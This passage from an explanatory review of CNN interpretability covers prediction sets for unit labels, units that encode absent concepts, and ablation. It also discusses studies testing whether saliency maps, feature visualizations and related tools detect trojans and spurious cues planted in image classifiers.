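Yan and colleagues therefore propose reporting a prediction set rather than a single label. The set is built by adding labels, most frequent first, until they account for, say, 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label, assuming that the right label is on the list and fits better than every other by some margin Δ. The bound is very sensitive to Δ. When fit is measured by accuracy, with 1,000 labels and 10,000 images, the bound is about 99.9% if Δ is 0.05 but practically zero if Δ is 0.04. Nobody knows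 Δ for a real unit, and it must be small whenever the list contains near-synonyms.

The proof also assumes the runs are independent samples of the world, but all 100 reuse the same images. If every dog in the original dataset is on grass, resampling can't show whether the unit responds to dogs or to grass. The prediction set is a good way to show uncertainty, but its stated coverage shouldn't be taken literally.

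### Units that respond to something missing

All these labels name things whose presence activates a unit. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study the reverse. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers its activation. A negative weight is enough to produce this, provided that something else activates the unit. Take a unit that computes ReLU(4b − 3l), where b measures features of a Border collie and l those of a Leonberger, another dog breed:

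| Photograph | b | l | Before the ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border collie | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Border collie with a patch of Leonberger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leonberger that partly resembles a collie | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The exemplars for this unit would all be collies without Leonberger features. A second unit that computes ReLU(4b) would have the same exemplars, and both could receive the label "Border collie". Maximizing the activation doesn't distinguish the units either, because the best image contains no Leonberger features. To find the difference, one has to look for inputs that minimize the value before the ReLU, as Cammarata and colleagues did for the curve detectors.

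Hesse and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with one of the patches that activated the unit least. These least-activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones for 2,036 of the 2,048 units.

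That number is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose the patches for their low activations, and almost any unit with negative weights will have inputs that suppress it. The examples they show are more informative, because the suppressing patches come from classes similar to the one the unit is important for. A unit important for Border collies was suppressed by patches of Leonbergers, which would help the network tell the breeds apart. However, the researchers selected three of the eight patches by hand for each example, so the pattern may look clearer than it is.

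Suppression can also change the network's prediction. When the researchers pasted eight such patches around the edges of each correctly classified photograph, the prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches also contain evidence for other classes. When they allowed only changes that raised no unit's activation, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%, so suppression alone has a real but much smaller effect.

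Hesse and colleagues trained a network on skin photographs in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. They then applied a standard correction that penalizes the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". When they put patches next to malignant lesions instead, the network recognized only 17% of them, because it still treated a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Penalizing this as well raised the figure to 43%. Because the patch lowers the "malignant" score, someone who looked only at what raises that score would not have found it.

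### What ablation adds to a label

Even a unit with a perfect label may have no effect on the answer, like unit C in the first section's toy table.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of ablating units whose function seemed clear from their exemplars. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. Similarly, Ji and colleagues report that ablating a ResNet-50 unit that responds to cats' eyes mainly harmed the recognition of cats.

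In these cases, the label predicted which classes would be affected, but it is a less reliable guide to how much. Across the AlexNet's units, a high IoU with a concept was associated with a larger drop for the worst-affected class, but class selectivity predicted the drop better. A unit that closely matches "bed" may contribute only a little to each of many classes.

Ablation can't confirm the label, however. If the bed unit actually responded to pillows, removing it would probably harm the same classes. Checking the label requires changing the input, such as by editing out the pillows and leaving the beds. To show that the network uses this unit to recognize bedrooms by their beds, researchers would have to combine ablation with image editing. Removing the bed from a photograph should lower the "bedroom" score, and should lower it less if the unit is already set to zero.

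Setting a unit to zero also does not measure what it contributes by staying off. In the photograph of the Leonberger above, the collie unit is already at zero, so ablating it changes nothing. But without the negative weight, the unit's activation would be 4, which is strong evidence for the wrong breed. To measure this contribution, researchers have to remove the negative weight and leave the unit in place.

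## Whether the tools find planted faults

Zeiler and Fergus redesigned AlexNet after looking at projections, ActiVis users noticed inactive neurons, and Summit's graph for tench showed unexpected hands. These cases show that a display can give people useful ideas, but not how many faults people missed, because nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a real network.

Researchers can get around this by breaking a network on purpose. They might add a small tag to every training image of one class, so that the network learns to recognize the tag. Then they measure whether a tool, or a person using it, can find the fault. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can tell when a picture looks meaningful but misleads. The test also concerns the network's behaviour, whereas the experiments on predicting activations concerned single units.

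The difficulty depends on what the user already knows:

| Task | What the user knows | What the user has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a fault | A specific suspicion, such as "it reads the tag" | Whether the suspicion is right |
| Locating a fault | That the network has a fault, and perhaps which class it affects | What triggers it |
| Discovering a fault | Nothing | Whether there is a fault, and what it is |

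### Confirming a suspicion

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained CNNs to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and name dog breeds. Some networks learned to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background that appeared only with one class. The researchers counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes changed its answer to the cue's class over 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened at most 10% of the time.

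They tested saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation, but no feature visualizations. If a faulty network sees a tagged image, the ideal saliency map marks only the tag. The table shows how similar the actual maps were to this ideal, where 1 means identical, and includes the maps of normal networks that ignored the tag:

| Saliency method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
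|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of faulty networks mark the tag, and guided backpropagation comes closest to the ideal. But on the dog photographs, the maps mark the tag about as clearly when the network doesn't use it. Someone who already suspected the tag would therefore feel confirmed whether or not the network used it. All the saliency methods did poorly on the blurred background.

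TCAV, another method in the study, needs example images of a concept, such as the tag. It estimates whether a class score rises when the activations move in the direction typical of those examples. It raised fewer false alarms and identified the tag and the stripes, but not the blur.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) gave saliency methods a similar task. They planted "trojans" in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, so that a small patch, such as a smiley face, made the network give a wrong answer. They ran 16 saliency methods on images containing the patch and compared each map with the patch's true position. On average, only five methods beat a simple edge detector, and only modestly. Neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation was among the five. Only occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus's method of covering parts of the image, beat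 the edge detector consistently.

Occlusion changes the input and measures the effect on the output. Anyone who already suspects a particular tag can do the same by pasting it onto other images, and a visualization adds little to that test. Adebayo and colleagues used it to check that their networks were faulty.

### Locating a trigger

The main experiment by Casper and colleagues is the most relevant one for synthetic images, because four of its nine tools were feature visualizations. The researchers planted 12 trojans in one ResNet-50 by training it further on altered data:

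| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the image | A smiley face makes the answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | A jaguar-fur style makes the answer "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the image | A fork makes the answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Each tool produced ten pictures per trojan. The researchers gave each tool the class that the trigger produced, but not the trigger itself. They then asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options, with a separate group of 100 for each tool and another for all the tools combined. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

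No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none succeeded in general on the style trojans. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a report on a later contest that used the same trojans, gives the best score as 49%. Showing people pictures from all nine tools gave the best result, though not by a significant margin.

The results for feature visualization depended on how the program represented the image. Synthetic images made with the Fourier method were among the worst and showed no compelling evidence of success. A program that maximized the same output neuron but used a small network to generate the pixels was among the best. An engineer who had tried only the Fourier method might have wrongly concluded that images that strongly activated the neuron contained no clue to the planted fault.

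This task is hard for activation maximization because, after training on the altered data, the "cicada" neuron responds to both cicadas and forks, like the earlier toy unit with two preferred patterns. The optimization may only ever find the cicada. Several other tools avoid this problem by searching for a patch that changes the network's answer on photographs of other things, which directly targets the faulty behaviour. Such tools made up most of the top group.

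Visualizing hidden neurons worked less well than visualizing the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network recognizes a trigger through several neurons together, and that pictures of single neurons add irrelevant features. The way they chose the neurons may also have contributed. They doubled each neuron's activation on ordinary validation images and kept the ten neurons that raised the target class's score most. This procedure would never choose a neuron that responds only to the smiley patch, because its activation on those images is zero and doubling it has no effect.

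Entrants in the 2024 contest also had to name four secret triggers without a list of options. Two of the five entries named all four. One of these, TextCAVs, tests words instead of making pictures. It uses CLIP to turn each word into a direction in the network's activations, and measures how strongly the class score responds to that direction. It then looks for words that strongly affect the score in the faulty network but not in an ordinary one. An entry based on feature visualization identified the spoon, carrot and chair, but guessed "Christmas tree" for the potted plant. These results are encouraging, although the entrants knew that the faults existed and which classes they affected.

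### Discovering that something is wrong

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether visualizations can reveal that a network is unusual at all. It compared 24 ResNet-50 networks trained in unusual ways to 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in their random seeds. It tested four saliency methods and one feature visualization, the caricature. A caricature is a synthetic image that exaggerates a layer's response to a photograph. The method creates it by maximizing the dot product between the layer's activations on the two images.

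A program did the judging. For each photograph, it computed

anomaly score = (mean distance from the suspect network's picture to the normal networks' pictures) / (mean distance between the normal networks' pictures),

using a measure of distance that agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. If the normal pictures are 0.3 apart on average and the suspect's picture is 0.6 from them on average, the score is 2. A tool "detected" a network if its average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every normal network.

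Ten networks had stark anomalies, such as training on very noisy images. These usually lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary images. The other 14 networks had subtle anomalies. Six of them had backdoors, which are triggers much like the trojans above. Four were trained on images with the class number printed in a corner, three were trained without any images of one class, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces.

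| Tool | Stark anomalies (10) | Backdoors (6) | Printed class numbers (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GradCAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided GradCAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(Guided GradCAM multiplies the maps of the two methods above it.)

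The tools did best on faults that an ordinary accuracy test would usually have revealed anyway. Caricatures did badly on the missing classes. Denain and Steinhardt take this as a sign that most learned features are shared between classes. If so, a missing class barely affects the hidden layers that a caricature shows.

They also tested whether the anomaly score was higher for images on which the network misbehaves than for ordinary ones. On this test, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the backdoors, although it had detected only one of the six backdoored networks from ordinary photographs. Caricatures had detected all six, but they scored between 0.37 and 0.60 in the three earliest layers tested, and only the last layer did fairly well (0.69 to 0.93). An engineer using caricatures might therefore learn that a network is strange without learning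 which images it misbehaves on, while one using Integrated Gradients would probably notice nothing until an image with the trigger turned up.

Denain and Steinhardt compared each map with those of 12 normal networks, which few engineers would have for their own network. The comparison cancels out anything that appears in every network's map, such as edges, so the high scores for backdoors don't contradict the poor results of saliency maps against an edge detector.

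Adebayo and colleagues tested discovery with people. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some of the participants about possible irrelevant cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
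|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (an averaged gradient map) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty network, and only after a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know what to look for. That is fair, though SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower unwarned participants' rating of the faulty network by a point. The lower ratings may reflect vague unease, since a rating doesn't show whether the participant had identified the cue.

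Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple images of shapes, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart by their explanations. On one dataset, it classified new networks from their saliency maps with 99–100% accuracy. It succeeded even on images of other classes without the cue, where a person would see nothing suspicious. However, the classifier had learned from 70 faulty networks with the same planted cue. The result shows that the fault leaves traces in the maps, but not that anyone could recognize the traces of a fault they had never seen.

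### Are natural faults different?

Planted faults may be unlike natural ones. Casper and colleagues accept this, and note that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the network's answer, so real faults may be harder to find. Denain and Steinhardt say that they designed their tests to be easy, and they regard failure as strong evidence against a tool but success as only weak evidence for it.

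Natural faults could also be easier to find than planted ones. Nobody would guess that a fork makes the network answer "cicada". Natural faults often come from patterns in the training data that people can notice and understand, such as hands in photographs of tench. A tool that fails to find the fork might still help with the hands. The best check is to look for natural faults that someone found with a tool and then confirmed by changing the input or the network.

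Casper and colleagues note that tools have found unknown faults in comparatively few cases, but they provide some themselves. One of their tools, SNAFUE, generates patches that fool a network and then searches for natural pictures with similar activations. Using it on an ordinary ResNet-18, they found that pasting a cat onto an envelope could change the answer to "carton". In a broad search between similar classes, 6.9% of the 50,000 natural patches changed the answer to the intended class at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from real images of that class.

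Several recent papers use different kinds of evidence to report natural faults in image classifiers. *UNBOX* (2026) generates images that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. For "baseball player", the images suggested outdoor sports in general more than baseball, though the generator may have added some of the scenery. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automatically searches a vision transformer for features that strongly influence a class but rarely belong with it in unbiased data. It found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier research had already reported. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* went further by ablating the graffiti feature, as described earlier.

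*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) found that a ResNet-50 trained on skin photographs relied on reflections and skin markers when classifying a benign condition. The paper looked for unusual groups among both the images and the network's features. On chest X-rays, grouping the images revealed a brightness artefact that grouping the features missed, so a display of features alone would not have revealed it.

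*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* gives the clearest example for a CNN. It used cropped exemplars to match a ResNet-50's neurons to a list of expected concepts, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the class "ox". Some important neurons matched nothing on the list. Those neurons' exemplars showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which tend to appear in the training photographs of oxen.

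They then generated images containing only such cues. When the generated images showed just a person, a palm tree or a cart, real photographs of oxen had a higher "ox" score over 98% of the time. When they showed all three, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five guesses for more than half of the images. The cues therefore affect the network's answer, but mostly in combination. Editing the ox out of real photographs would be a better test, because generated images may differ from photographs in other ways.

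The same researchers also tried to repair a VGG-16 that detects skin cancer. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer raised its accuracy on melanomas from 71.4% to 72.8%, but the network remained highly sensitive to the irrelevant cues.
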